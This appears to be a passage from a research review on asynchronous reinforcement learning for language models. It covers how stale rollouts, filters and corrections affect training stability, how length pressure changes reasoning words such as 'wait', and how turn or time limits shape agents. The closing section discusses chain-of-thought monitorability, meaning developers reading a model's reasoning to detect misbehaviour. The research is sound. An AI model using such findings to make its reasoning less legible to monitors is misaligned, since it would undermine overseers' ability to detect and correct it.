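The developers checked part of this over 50 updates. Compared with an unfiltered run, PACE lowered the waiting staleness of the data that reached training but did not lower generation staleness by a comparable amount, so the filter did not remove most of the slow work. It still rejected groups with high generation staleness more often than others. The paper does not compare these rejection rates with those of the raw-age filter or break them down by token count. In the runs without tools, PACE also calculated drift from at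 most 1,024 tokens of a response, a small part of a long one.

The extra calculation adds little time. An average step took 28.2 seconds with full PACE, 26.5 with the raw-age filter, 26.2 with no filter and 97.0 in the synchronous run.

*RollVerify* (2026) independently supports filtering rollouts by their measured drift from the current policy. When partial rollouts above an age limit were discarded, the model's choice of words still became increasingly random and accuracy fell. Discarding rollouts by measured drift worked much better, and stricter thresholds generally brought larger gains. This suggests that age is a poor guide to which rollouts do damage. Measured drift may still treat long rollouts unfairly, depending on how the measure combines the tokens.

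### Averaging over the rollout

Li and colleagues propose to remove the length bias from their own filter by replacing the maximum with an average. The simplest version rejects a rollout if

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}|r_t-1| > \delta,$$

where $r_t$ is the token's importance ratio and they recommend a threshold $\delta$ between 0.03 and 0.10. A second version gives more weight to deviations that have a lot of text after them, then divides by the total weight so that the result stays comparable across lengths.

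An average can favour long rollouts, because it dilutes a single large deviation. Suppose one token has become 101 times as likely, while the others deviate by about 1.6%. In a 1,000-token rollout the average is 0.116, so a filter with a threshold of 0.10 rejects the rollout. In a 30,000-token rollout the average is 0.019, so the rollout passes. The average is also neutral between long and short rollouts only if their tokens have drifted equally, which in-flight updates make unlikely.

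The paper's experiments tested neither length-neutral version. They used the maximum and a plain average of the KL divergence, and checked only whether training stayed stable. The filter in *FlashREINFORCE* also uses an average, so it should be less biased against long rollouts than a filter on the maximum.

### Keeping the recent part of a long rollout

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes a compromise between keeping and discarding stale rollouts. The system counts a token as fresh if its policy lag is within a limit. It admits a rollout if the share of fresh tokens reaches a threshold, then masks the stale opening so that only the fresh part affects the update. Its developers chose this rule because discarding a whole rollout over a few stale tokens wastes the computation used to generate it.

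In an invented example, tokens count as fresh if they are at most eight versions old, at least half of a rollout must be fresh, and the model updates every five minutes. Only text from the last 40 minutes is then fresh when a rollout finishes. A filter on the oldest token would reject any rollout longer than 40 minutes, while the gateway admits rollouts of up to 80 minutes, assuming a steady writing speed and no time in the queue. A six-hour rollout is only 11% fresh, so the system still discards it. In general, the gateway still limits duration, but it raises the maximum by a factor of one over the required share.

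As with partial rollouts, masking the opening also means the model gets no direct credit for its choice of approach. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a related scheme that masks tokens with excessive lag. It need not discard any rollout, but it too masks the earliest text of the longest ones. Neither report compares runs with and without its rule, so neither measures how much data from long rollouts its rule preserves.

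### Clipping rollouts fairly by length

Only one of these remedies, clipping whole rollouts by their importance ratio, has been tested for acceptance at different lengths. This clipping acts as a filter because a clipped rollout adds nothing to the update. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (Mao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) examined 217,454 rollouts and found that the standard deviation of the log-ratio grew with rollout length $T$, at roughly $0.03\sqrt{T}$.

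Three kinds of limit then behave very differently. RLOO, in the version they tested, sets a fixed limit on the whole-sequence ratio. GSPO sets a fixed limit on the geometric mean, which amounts to a limit on the total log-ratio that grows in proportion to length. Their own method, FSPO, lets the limit grow with the square root of length. If each rule clipped exactly half of all 1,000-token rollouts, a normal distribution centred on zero would give these clipping rates:

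| Limit on the log-ratio | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed (RLOO) | 3% | 50% | 83% |
| Proportional to length (GSPO) | 83% | 50% | 3% |
| Proportional to square root of length (FSPO) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Real rates are lower, partly because clipping also depends on the sign of the advantage, but the measured rates followed the same patterns.

Mao and colleagues measured the bias as the share of accepted rollouts that would have to move to a different length to restore the original mix. Excluding responses under 1,000 tokens, it was 16.2% for RLOO, 26.4% for GSPO and 3.7% for FSPO while training Qwen3-8B-Base. FSPO's square-root rule therefore removed most of the bias. GSPO's bias favoured long responses.

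FSPO also reached the highest average accuracy on three mathematics tests, 49.8% compared with 47.8% for RLOO and 47.0% for GSPO. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, RLOO's best average was slightly higher than FSPO's. To check whether FSPO did well only because it accepted more long rollouts, the researchers gave RLOO a much wider fixed limit, but RLOO did no better. Each result comes from a single run. The runs made four updates per batch, so the data was much fresher than in many asynchronous systems.

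RLOO clipped long rollouts more often, yet its responses eventually became extremely long, and much of the added text was filler. GSPO clipped short rollouts more often and was slow to lengthen its responses. Mao and colleagues suggest that RLOO's clipping suppressed the penalties for long wrong answers, so the model never learned to avoid them. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the earlier arithmetic on cancelled rollouts, where the effect depended on whether the slow rollouts mostly succeeded or failed. Developers therefore need to record the reward of each rejected rollout, as well as its length, to predict the effect of an age limit.

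## What happened when researchers made rollouts staler on purpose?

Plain GRPO collapsed when rollouts were too old for the learning rate. With better corrections, models trained on rollouts 16, 128 or even 256 updates old matched the accuracy of models trained on fresh ones. But most of these experiments measured only reward, accuracy and stability, so they provide little evidence about whether stale data makes a model's answers shorter.

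In early tests, staler rollouts slowed learning rather than making it collapse. In 2019, OpenAI found that a staleness of about eight versions significantly slowed learning in OpenAI Five, its system for playing the video game Dota 2. OpenAI designed the final system to keep staleness between zero and one. In 2024, Noukhovitch and colleagues found that language models learning from human preferences performed worse as their training data got staler, although the effect was smaller in larger models.

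### Slower learning, collapse and changed behaviour

Stale data can slow learning, so that the model needs more updates to reach the same reward. It can also make the model collapse, suddenly losing much of its reward without recovering. Or the model can reach the same reward with different behaviour, for instance by writing shorter answers or by solving more easy problems and fewer hard ones. A single accuracy score can't distinguish a slow run from a collapsed one, and it can miss a change in behaviour.

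Two results from FlashREINFORCE show how easily that can happen, although neither experiment tested the effect of staleness. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. Under GRPO, the model stopped using the tool within about 200 updates, yet it scored 32.3% on the Minerva test, compared with 28.8% for the FlashREINFORCE model, which used the tool about three times per problem. GRPO did much worse on the other two tests. In another experiment, they switched a run to token averaging for about 150 updates. Reward fell only from 0.430 to 0.403, but the average response grew from 2,573 to 3,947 tokens and the share of truncated responses rose from 18.8% to 45.3%.

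### When does plain GRPO collapse?

In *GAC*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics with rollouts 0, 8, 16 or 32 updates old. The run on fresh rollouts was stable. The other runs collapsed and never recovered, at around update 220 with rollouts 8 updates old, update 150 with rollouts 16 updates old, and update 130 with rollouts 32 updates old.

Before each collapse, consecutive gradients began to point in similar directions. In training with fresh rollouts, they were almost perpendicular, so each update moved the model in a largely new direction. At a lag of 16, the similarity had risen by update 80, well before reward fell.

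Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, explain how lag and learning rate combine to cause this. AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size, so the size of a step depends mainly on the learning rate $\eta$. After $k$ updates, the current policy can be at most $k\eta U$ away from the behaviour policy, where $U$ is the largest possible step before multiplying by the learning rate. If the gradient changes smoothly with the behaviour policy, then

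$$\|\text{bias}\| \le C\,U\,k\,\eta,$$

where the bias is the difference between the average gradients from stale and fresh rollouts, and $C$ measures how sensitive the gradient is to the behaviour policy. Doubling either the lag or the learning rate doubles the limit on the bias.

The bound doesn't show whether the bias slows the model's recent movement or pushes it further in the same direction. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can do either. Suppose a model's success rate on a hard problem has risen from 10% to 20% since it generated the rollouts. The stale rewards have a standard deviation of 0.3 instead of 0.4, so the update is a third too large. If the success rate on an easy problem has risen from 80% to 90%, the standard deviation is 0.4 instead of 0.3, so the update is a quarter too small. Stale data therefore amplifies progress on hard problems and dampens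 it on easy ones. This calculation assumes large groups, exact importance weights and no clipping. Song and colleagues note that clipping tends to oppose recent movement.

They then tested combinations of lag and learning rate on Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, using plain GRPO and responses of up to 4,096 tokens. They refreshed the behaviour policy every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the lag rose from zero to 7, 15 or 31 updates and then reset. The table shows the update at which training collapsed, which was the same for both models.

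| Refresh interval | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $2\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 updates | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Training collapsed whenever the interval times the learning rate was at least $3.2\times10^{-6}$, and was always stable when the product was $1.6\times10^{-6}$ or less. Further runs with the 3-billion-parameter model narrowed the gap between these values: at an interval of 32, a learning rate of $8\times10^{-8}$ (a product of $2.56\times10^{-6}$) stayed stable for about 1,400 updates. Doubling the interval therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate to keep training stable.

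Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. Each failed when the number of updates times the learning rate reached $3.2\times10^{-5}$, except Qwen3-8B, which was tested only at an interval of 16 and failed at twice that value. The agreement is exact partly because the researchers could date a collapse only to the nearest refresh. At an interval of 32, a collapse recorded at update 32 could have begun anywhere in the first cycle. Repeating the 3-billion-parameter runs at that interval gave the same results with all three random seeds.

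A short test can therefore make an unstable setting look safe. At an interval of 32 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$, training collapsed at update 320, so a 300-update experiment would have missed it. Gradient similarity rose only shortly before the collapse, so it gave little warning in that run. Xu and colleagues had much earlier warnings, but their runs used a learning rate ten times as high.

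The collapse times in the two papers differ. Xu and colleagues' runs all used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and collapsed sooner at higher lags, whereas lag didn't affect the timing in Song and colleagues' runs. At the same learning rate, Song and colleagues' Llama models collapsed by update 32 and their Qwen3-8B by update 64, while Xu and colleagues' smaller Qwen model lasted at least 130 updates. The trade-off between lag and learning rate probably applies more widely than the specific numbers, which developers would have to measure for their own model and data.

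### Which corrections kept stale training stable?

Zheng, Zhao and Chen (2025) asked whether old rollouts contain too little information or whether GRPO uses them poorly. When they removed clipping and trained on rollouts 256 updates old, the model at first did better than with clipping and sometimes matched training on fresh data, but then it collapsed. They call this pattern "prosperity before collapse". It suggests that the old rollouts were still informative but the update was too noisy without a limit.

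The M2PO method limits the average squared size of the importance weights in a batch by masking the tokens that contribute most until the average falls below a threshold. It masks far fewer tokens than GRPO's clipping. Even when every rollout was at least 256 updates old, training with M2PO was stable and matched the average accuracy of training on fresh rollouts across eight mathematics benchmarks.

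GAC, the method that Xu and colleagues propose, acts on the gradient instead. It measures the cosine similarity between the current gradient and the previous one. It leaves the update unchanged if the similarity is at most 0.05. Between 0.05 and 0.3, it shrinks the part of the gradient that points along the previous one. At 0.2, for example, it keeps a quarter of that part and all of the rest. It skips the update if the similarity is 0.3 or more.

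The researchers compared GAC with plain GRPO, M2PO and the method in *BAPO* (2025), which adjusts the clipping limits during training. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, with a lag of 16 for every method except the fresh baseline.

| Model | Fresh GRPO | Stale GRPO | M2PO | BAPO | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.9% | 21.4% | 22.8% | 22.0% | 24.9% |
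| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.9% | 32.9% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.4% | 47.0% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8% | 48.0% | 49.8% | 49.3% | 53.7% |

GAC came within half a point of training on fresh rollouts on every model. With Qwen3-8B, the other methods fell 4.0 to 5.8 points behind. The unfiltered asynchronous runs in the PACE experiments also lost accuracy. With one score per run, we can't tell how much of these losses came from slow learning and how much from instability.

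Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, link training collapse to a drop in effective sample size. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a lag of up to 10, weighting each rollout by its whole-sequence importance ratio, capped at 8. The effective sample size declined and then collapsed, so a few rollouts dominated each update. The policy then moved sharply away from the one generating the rollouts, and reward and test accuracy dropped.

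Their method, VCPO, keeps the capped weights but lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls:

$$\eta_{\text{new}} = \eta\,\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{stale}}}{\rho_{\text{fresh}}}},$$

where each $\rho$ is an effective sample size divided by the batch size. If the ratio falls to a quarter of its value in fresh training, the learning rate halves. VCPO also chooses a baseline that minimises the noise in the weighted gradient. The table compares it with fresh training.

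| Task | Maximum lag | Accuracy, fresh | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, fresh | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

In a stress test, VCPO stayed stable with a maximum lag of 128 and still matched fresh training.

Reducing the fixed learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ made the capped-weight run more stable, consistent with the trade-off Song and colleagues found, but the model learned more slowly and finished with lower accuracy. Adding a penalty for moving away from a reference model did not prevent collapse at a maximum lag of 12, and it lowered peak accuracy.

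FlashREINFORCE provides the longest stable runs. The filtered 1.5-billion-parameter run described earlier lasted 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, and its average AIME accuracy rose by 12 percentage points. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, trained for 1,450 updates at a lag of about eight. Over the last 450 updates, its average on three mathematics tests stayed between 63.7% and 66.8%. These runs show that training on stale rollouts can remain stable for a long time, but neither has a matching run on fresh data, so they don't measure how much the lag hurt performance.

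Hu and colleagues ran a small controlled test of lag on another 1.5-billion-parameter model. One run collected a new batch for every update. The other collected four batches from one version of the model and used them in turn, so the last was three updates old by the time it was used. After 800 updates, the first run averaged 28.45% on three tests and the second 26.80%. Both learned steadily enough to compare, so this looks more like slower learning than collapse, though a 1.65-point gap between two single runs is weak evidence.

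### Did staleness change how the models behaved?

*BAPO* is one of the few papers to measure behaviour at different lags. Under GRPO, as the data became staler, training became less stable, clipping removed more tokens, and entropy, which measures how varied a model's choice of tokens is, fell more steeply. Lower entropy suggests that the model was exploring fewer alternatives, but entropy doesn't measure the length of its answers.

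Clipping may be part of the cause. Zheng and colleagues found that many of the tokens GRPO clips in stale data are high-entropy, meaning the model has several plausible ways to continue. They argue that these tokens are pivotal for reasoning. If so, training on stale data could discourage new lines of thought even when the rollouts contain plenty of them. M2PO masks fewer tokens, which should reduce this effect.

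Entropy can also rise when stale training goes wrong. When Hu and colleagues used drift to filter individual tokens instead of whole rollouts, entropy rose from 0.37 to 5.6 and accuracy on one competition fell from 51.9% to 26.3%. The model's output had become close to random, rather than settling on a few familiar methods.

Some evidence suggests that where text falls in a response also matters. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studies runs that reuse the same rollouts for many updates. It identifies drift in the late tokens of responses with negative advantages as the source of GRPO's failure. Long wrong answers contain more late tokens, so they might be more exposed to this failure, but confirming that would require comparing drift across responses of different lengths.

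Direct evidence on response length is scarcer. In the 6,000-update FlashREINFORCE run, responses became shorter and entropy settled, but staleness is only one possible reason. The run used the same small DeepSeek-R1 distillation as the length-cap experiments. Most of that model's AIME responses originally exceeded this run's cap of 8,192 tokens, so the cap alone could have shortened them. Per-response averaging, which favours short correct answers, could also have contributed. A matching run with fresh rollouts would show whether staleness played a part.

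Xu and colleagues did not report response length or entropy, but they did report scores for each benchmark, which allows a rough comparison by difficulty. Across the four models, GRPO's average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 was 18% to 35% lower, in relative terms, at a lag of 16 than with fresh rollouts. On the easier MATH-500, it was 2% to 9% lower.

That could indicate damage to long reasoning, but a model that had learned less overall would probably show a similar pattern, because hard problems leave more room for a proportional loss. GAC also brought average AIME accuracy to within 0.2 points of fresh training, or above it, on all four models. So the models could still learn to solve hard problems from stale rollouts once the updates were stable.

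Song and colleagues reported reward, accuracy and gradient similarity, while Huang and colleagues also tracked effective sample size and the distance between policies. Neither team plotted response length or entropy as the lag increased. For instance, VCPO matches fresh training on MATH-500, which rules out a large loss of accuracy, but the two models could still produce responses of different lengths.

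### Why do the tolerated lags differ so much?

The same lag figure can describe very different data. In Song and colleagues' experiments, an interval of 16 means that lag cycles between 0 and 15 and averages 7.5, whereas in Xu and colleagues' a lag of 16 means that the behaviour policy is 16 updates behind. Huang and colleagues report the maximum lag, and Hu and colleagues report an approximate lag for the whole run. The experiments also differ in how much data each update uses and how long the responses can be.

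| Experiment | What the lag describes | Learning rate | Prompts × attempts per update | Response limit (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Refresh interval | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 256 × 8 | 4,096 |
| Huang and colleagues, mathematics | Maximum | $10^{-6}$ | 32 × 16 | 2,048 |
| Huang and colleagues, tools | Maximum | $10^{-6}$ | 128 × 16 | 12,288 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.5B model | Approximate lag | $10^{-6}$ at peak | 128 × 1 | 8,192 |

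M2PO worked much better in one setting than in another. Its developers reported no loss of performance at a lag of 256, but Huang and colleagues could not train stably with it at a maximum lag of 12, or reliably at 10, even with the recommended threshold. At times it masked nearly every token. Huang and colleagues suggest that M2PO's developers used rollouts of one fixed age, while their own batches mixed rollouts of different ages, including some generated by several versions of the policy. Mixing ages would widen the spread of the importance weights.

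This can't be the whole explanation, because M2PO also lost four points with Qwen3-8B in Xu and colleagues' tests, which used a single lag for each run. M2PO did better in Lei and colleagues' tests, where it finished 1.4 points behind their prefix-weight method in a setting further from fresh training. A correction that works at one lag in one system may therefore fail at a much smaller lag in another.

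Batch size could also affect the limit. Song and colleagues' boundary for the 3-billion-parameter Llama, converted to average lag, lies between $1.24\times10^{-6}$ and $1.55\times10^{-6}$. The 6,000-update FlashREINFORCE run began at about $4\times10^{-6}$, roughly three times as high, and did not collapse. In Song and colleagues' model of the feedback, random gradient noise helps break up a persistent drift, so the boundary rises in proportion to the noise. FlashREINFORCE used 128 rollouts per update instead of 2,048, which should make the noise about four times as large. That would be enough to explain stability at a lag of four, but not at eight. Neither team tested this explanation, and the runs also differ in model, loss and learning-rate schedule.

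Whole-sequence weights work less well on longer tasks. Huang and colleagues' capped-weight run on tool use collapsed at a maximum lag of two. Even with fresh rollouts, its effective sample size was 55% of the batch, compared with a reference value of 100% for the shorter mathematics task. This fits the earlier calculation that small per-token differences add up over a long rollout. Token weights avoid that problem, which may be why FlashREINFORCE could train on tool-use rollouts of up to 18,432 tokens at a lag of about eight.

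Some collapses that look like effects of staleness may come from the software. Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, trained Qwen3-8B-Base with no stale rollouts but generated the text in a less precise number format than they used for training. By iteration 30 of GRPO, the model scored lower on all five benchmarks than it had before training. A test of staleness therefore needs a zero-lag run on the same software and hardware. Huang and colleagues included one when they trained a small model on school mathematics, using GPUs known to enlarge the mismatch between generation and training. The zero-lag run trained smoothly, while most of the existing methods they tried at a maximum lag of 12 collapsed, so the mismatch alone was not enough to cause those failures.

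## Do these shortcuts change how a model reasons, or only how much it writes?

Pressure to be brief can change how a model reasons, but researchers have measured this much less often than length. Most of the evidence comes from counting words such as "wait", which models often write before rechecking a step or changing course. In the one run that compared several kinds of reasoning word, the count of rechecking words fell about as much as the length of the text, and the count of planning words fell further. Word counts are a poor measure of deliberation. There is even less evidence about agents' persistence and use of tools.

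### Which kinds of step shrink under length pressure?

Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, trained the small DeepSeek-R1 distillation that many of the length-cap experiments used. They did not cut responses off at their target length. Responses could run to about 31,000 tokens, and those longer than a target $L_t$ lost some reward:

$$\tilde r = \text{clip}\left(r - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \frac{|y|}{L_t} - 1\right),\; -1,\; 1\right).$$

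Here $r$ is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The system raises $\lambda$ when the average response is longer than the target and lowers it when the average is shorter. With a target of 4,000 tokens and $\lambda$ at its starting value of 0.1, a correct 8,000-token answer gets a reward of 0.9. Under a 4,000-token cap, it would have counted as wrong.

The researchers counted three groups of words in the model's answers to AIME problems as training went on. The last column shows these counts divided by average answer length.

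| Measure, per response | Start | End | Change | Per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 16,900 | 6,200 | −63% | |
| Summary words ("so", "therefore") | 63.5 | 26 | −59% | 3.8 → 4.2 |
| Rethinking words ("wait", "recheck") | 9.4 | 3.7 | −61% | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Planning words ("first", "step") | 30.5 | 9.2 | −70% | 1.8 → 1.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model dropped redundant self-checking, kept the checks it needed, and began to plan less explicitly. The counts don't support the claim that it dropped redundant self-checking. Rethinking words became slightly more frequent per token, so the model seems to have shortened its checking along with the rest of its reasoning. Only planning shrank noticeably faster than the text as a whole.

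The model still rechecked about 60% less often per problem. Its accuracy hardly changed, from 31.4% to 30.4% on AIME 2024 and from 23.1% to 24.6% on AIME 2025, which suggests that most of the lost checks had added little to accuracy. But RL on mathematics normally improves this model. DeepScaleR gained about 14 points on AIME 2024 from the same starting point, so there could have been some harm that other learning offset.

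Accuracy did fall in a stronger model, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen. Training it with a target of 8,000 tokens shortened its answers by 38% and lowered its average accuracy on four competitions from 75.5% to 70.1%. The word counts cover only the smaller model, so they can't show which steps disappeared from the stronger model's answers, where accuracy fell most.

### Habits that spread from hard problems to easy ones

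A model can also check its work more often on problems where doing so brings no benefit. In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked problems that a model solved on every attempt from the start of training. Under GRPO, answers to these problems have zero advantage, so they provide no training signal. The model's answers to them still grew longer, on both training and test problems.

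Wu and colleagues also counted reasoning words such as "however", "verify" and "wait" on test problems of different difficulty. The counts rose on easy problems and even more on hard ones. They infer that the model learns to hesitate and verify on hard problems and carries the habit over to easy ones, because the same policy answers both. That is plausible, but their list also includes "so", "then", "if" and "all", which any longer text will contain more of, so the increase may partly reflect longer responses.

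If habits do spread in this way, pressure to be brief could spread too. Wu and colleagues' remedy, Dynamic Outlier Truncation, provides some evidence that it does. The method acts only when every attempt at a problem is correct. It truncates any response longer than the group's average plus three standard deviations, provided this removes at least 32 tokens, and rescores it. A response that loses its final answer fails. In a group of 32 attempts, one such failure gets an advantage of −5.57, while the other 31 attempts get +0.18 each.

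The rule altered fewer than 0.5% of responses, all of them on problems the model was already solving. With the DeepSeek-R1 distillation and an 8,000-token cap, it still shortened answers on the much harder AIME 2024 problems by 25%, from 6,879 tokens in an otherwise identical run to 5,151. Accuracy was 52.2% with the rule and 51.5% without it, so the shorter answers apparently left out little that the model needed to solve the problems.

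Accuracy depended on which long responses the rule cut. When the researchers applied the same threshold to every group, including problems the model sometimes failed, AIME 2024 accuracy was 4.4 points lower, at 47.8%, with almost the same average length. This compares only one run of each kind, but it suggests that the longest attempts at problems the model sometimes fails contain reasoning worth keeping. A length cap cuts long responses whether or not the model reliably solves the problem, and it mostly affects hard problems.

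The rule also changed how the model explored. Before, the model often had several plausible ways to continue when it reached a reasoning word. Under the rule, those choices quickly became almost fixed. A token count would not have revealed this narrowing. Choices also tend to narrow in ordinary RL, so length pressure may not be the only cause. Wu and colleagues added a penalty that slows large changes to a small set of tokens, and without it AIME 2024 accuracy was 47.9%.

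Stale data might affect the same words through clipping, which removed many of them in the DLER experiments. But none of the staleness experiments described earlier counted how often the model checked its work or changed approach at different policy lags.

### The experiment that erased "wait"

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested what RL does to a reasoning word that a model has just learned. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which almost never writes "wait", on 512 short, correct solutions in which sentences opened with "Wait,". They then trained it with GRPO for 400 steps. For comparison, they fine-tuned other models on the same solutions with "Wait," replaced by "Next," or deleted.

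After fine-tuning, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens, but after RL it never used the word in about 3.1 million tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

RL could have removed "wait" merely because the word tended to appear in responses that ran too long. Responses could have at most 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's responses reached that limit and received no reward. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, having decided beforehand to count the word only in finished responses. They would attribute its disappearance to the length limit if it kept at least half of its earlier frequency, and to a penalty on the word itself if it kept less than a fifth.

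| | 3,072-token limit | 8,192-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated before RL | 48.4% | 23.3% |
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens in finished responses, before RL | 6.91 | 7.45 |
| The same, after RL | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Accuracy before and after RL | 41.0% → 77.6% | 43.9% → 68.2% |

With the higher limit, the word's frequency fell to about 0.03% of its earlier level. Kou and colleagues conclude that RL penalised the marker itself, not only long responses.

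The control reduced the length pressure but didn't remove it, since 23.3% of responses were still truncated at the start. Counting "wait" only in finished responses doesn't solve this, because a penalty on truncated responses also changes how the model writes finished ones. Two details still favour the researchers' reading. In a check before the control began, "wait" was slightly rarer per token across all responses than in finished ones, so truncated responses did not use it unusually often. During RL, "wait" almost disappeared, but truncation fell only to 18.6%. It should have fallen further if the model had dropped the word mainly to fit under the cap. Masking truncated responses, or raising the limit until hardly any reached it, would be a cleaner test.

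The claim that training "penalised the word itself" also needs qualifying. When the solutions contained "Next," instead of "Wait,", "Next," fell to 12% of its earlier frequency under the 3,072-token limit. RL seems to remove much of any newly taught opening, though it removes "Wait," more completely. It probably did disfavour "Wait," specifically to some extent, because "Next," became almost five times as common in the runs where "Wait," disappeared.

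None of this shows that the model stopped checking its work. The researchers could swap "Wait," for "Next," in otherwise identical solutions, which suggests that the word often did not introduce a real check and that RL may have removed only the word. A habit learned from a large body of real reasoning seems to last longer. Kou and colleagues also measured DeepScaleR, whose training began with an 8,000-token cap, and found that its finished responses contained "wait" 4.07 times per 1,000 tokens, compared with 3.65 for the model it started from.

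### Why counts of "wait" are weak evidence of deliberation

The DeepScaleR figures change direction if the count includes unfinished responses, with the word falling from 5.04 to 4.15 uses per 1,000 tokens. Responses that hit the limit are often repetitive, so a model that learns to finish can seem to reflect less even if the main change is that it loops less.

Models can also improve greatly without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 runs that applied RL directly to base models that hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens. Some models use other words for a similar purpose. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, which was trained on reasoning traces, rarely writes "wait" but opens sentences with "but" 98 times per 1,000 tokens. Counting only "wait" would make it look as if this model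 almost never expresses doubt.

A rise in the use of "wait" is just as hard to interpret. When OLMo-3's developers applied RL directly to the base version of this open 7-billion-parameter model, the frequency of "wait" rose from 4.9 to 12.4 per 1,000 tokens. To test what the word indicated, Kou and colleagues gave the model partly finished solutions, some with an inserted arithmetic error, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences.

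| Model | "Wait" after an error | "Wait" after correct steps |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 base | 47.1% | 19.9% |
| After RL | 73.7% | 25.4% |

After RL, the model detected errors more often, but it also wrote "wait" more often after correct steps. If one step in ten contained an error (a rate assumed for illustration), the share of "waits" that follow an error would rise from about 21% before RL to 24% after it. Most of the extra "waits" would still follow correct steps.

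The word "wait" can become more or less common for reasons unrelated to checking. Sampling settings alone make a large difference. At a lower temperature, the trained OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29.1% of its responses reached the length limit. The training recipe also matters. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, the word fell to 0.81 times its original frequency, whereas it had risen to 1.58 times by the same step in the OLMo-3 developers' run.

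Another model may not identify the checks reliably. Human experts labelled 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and its RL-trained version, without knowing which model had written each one. Their labels showed the share of sentences that revised something rising from 1.3% in the base model to 15.9% in the RL-trained version. One AI judge's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, because it labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions. A second AI judge's labels showed a rise, as the experts' did.

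The inserted-error test is a better starting point for studying length caps because it gives every model the same opportunity to check for errors. Researchers could train one model under a high cap and another under a low cap, insert the same errors for both, and record whether each model corrects them and still reaches the right answer. This would also count checks that a model makes without stating them.

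### Turn and time limits for agents

For agents, the kind of limit affects which behaviour training discourages. Suppose an agent repairs a program by editing it and rerunning its tests. An edit takes one minute, the full tests take four, and partial tests take 30 seconds. With a one-hour limit, the agent can complete 12 rounds with full tests or 40 with partial ones. If a hard bug needs 15 rounds and a timeout counts as a failure, training favours partial tests.

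Under a limit of 20 turns, the agent would have no reason to prefer the partial test, because both kinds of test use one turn. It could instead save turns by combining an edit and a test in a single command, which would raise the number of rounds from 10 to 20. A cap on tokens would encourage it to think less between edits or to print less of the test output. Average response length would not distinguish these changes, and the switch to partial tests could increase it, because more rounds would fit into the hour.

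*FALCA* (2026) describes training search agents in a loop where a searcher gathers evidence and a falsifier tries to refute the proposed answer. Each rollout has a time limit so that slow web pages and long refutation attempts don't hold up the batch. Time spent checking an answer therefore counts towards the same limit as time spent waiting for web pages. Whether this makes an agent check less would depend on how often rollouts reach the limit and how the system scores those that do.

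Cancelling slow rollouts does not always make an agent give up sooner. In T1, tool calls increased during training even though the scheduler cancelled rollouts that were slower than others. A fixed turn limit might have a different effect, because it would stop more attempts as agents became more persistent.

Wu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of text and actions by testing Qwen3-4B on a tool-use benchmark before and after training it with Dynamic Outlier Truncation.

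| Model | Score | Response length (tokens) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 64.9 | 1,415 | 3.03 |
| 16,000-token training cap | 63.9 | 1,034 | 3.07 |
| 32,000-token training cap | 65.0 | 1,118 | 3.03 |

The model wrote 21% to 27% less but took as many steps as before, so on short tasks a model can cut its commentary without doing less. The training problems were mathematical and the tasks took only about three steps, so this is weak evidence about whether an agent trained under a turn limit would abandon a search that needs a hundred steps. Tool use can also disappear when the limits stay the same, as it did under GRPO in the FlashREINFORCE comparison.

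### Is shorter reasoning easier to monitor?

Developers also read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, to detect misbehaviour. How well this works is called monitorability, and it can change even if accuracy does not. The evidence on how length affects monitorability is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that RL can make reasoning more monitorable, but that allowing longer contexts during training may reduce this gain even when performance improves. This suggests that a moderate cap on length might help monitorability.

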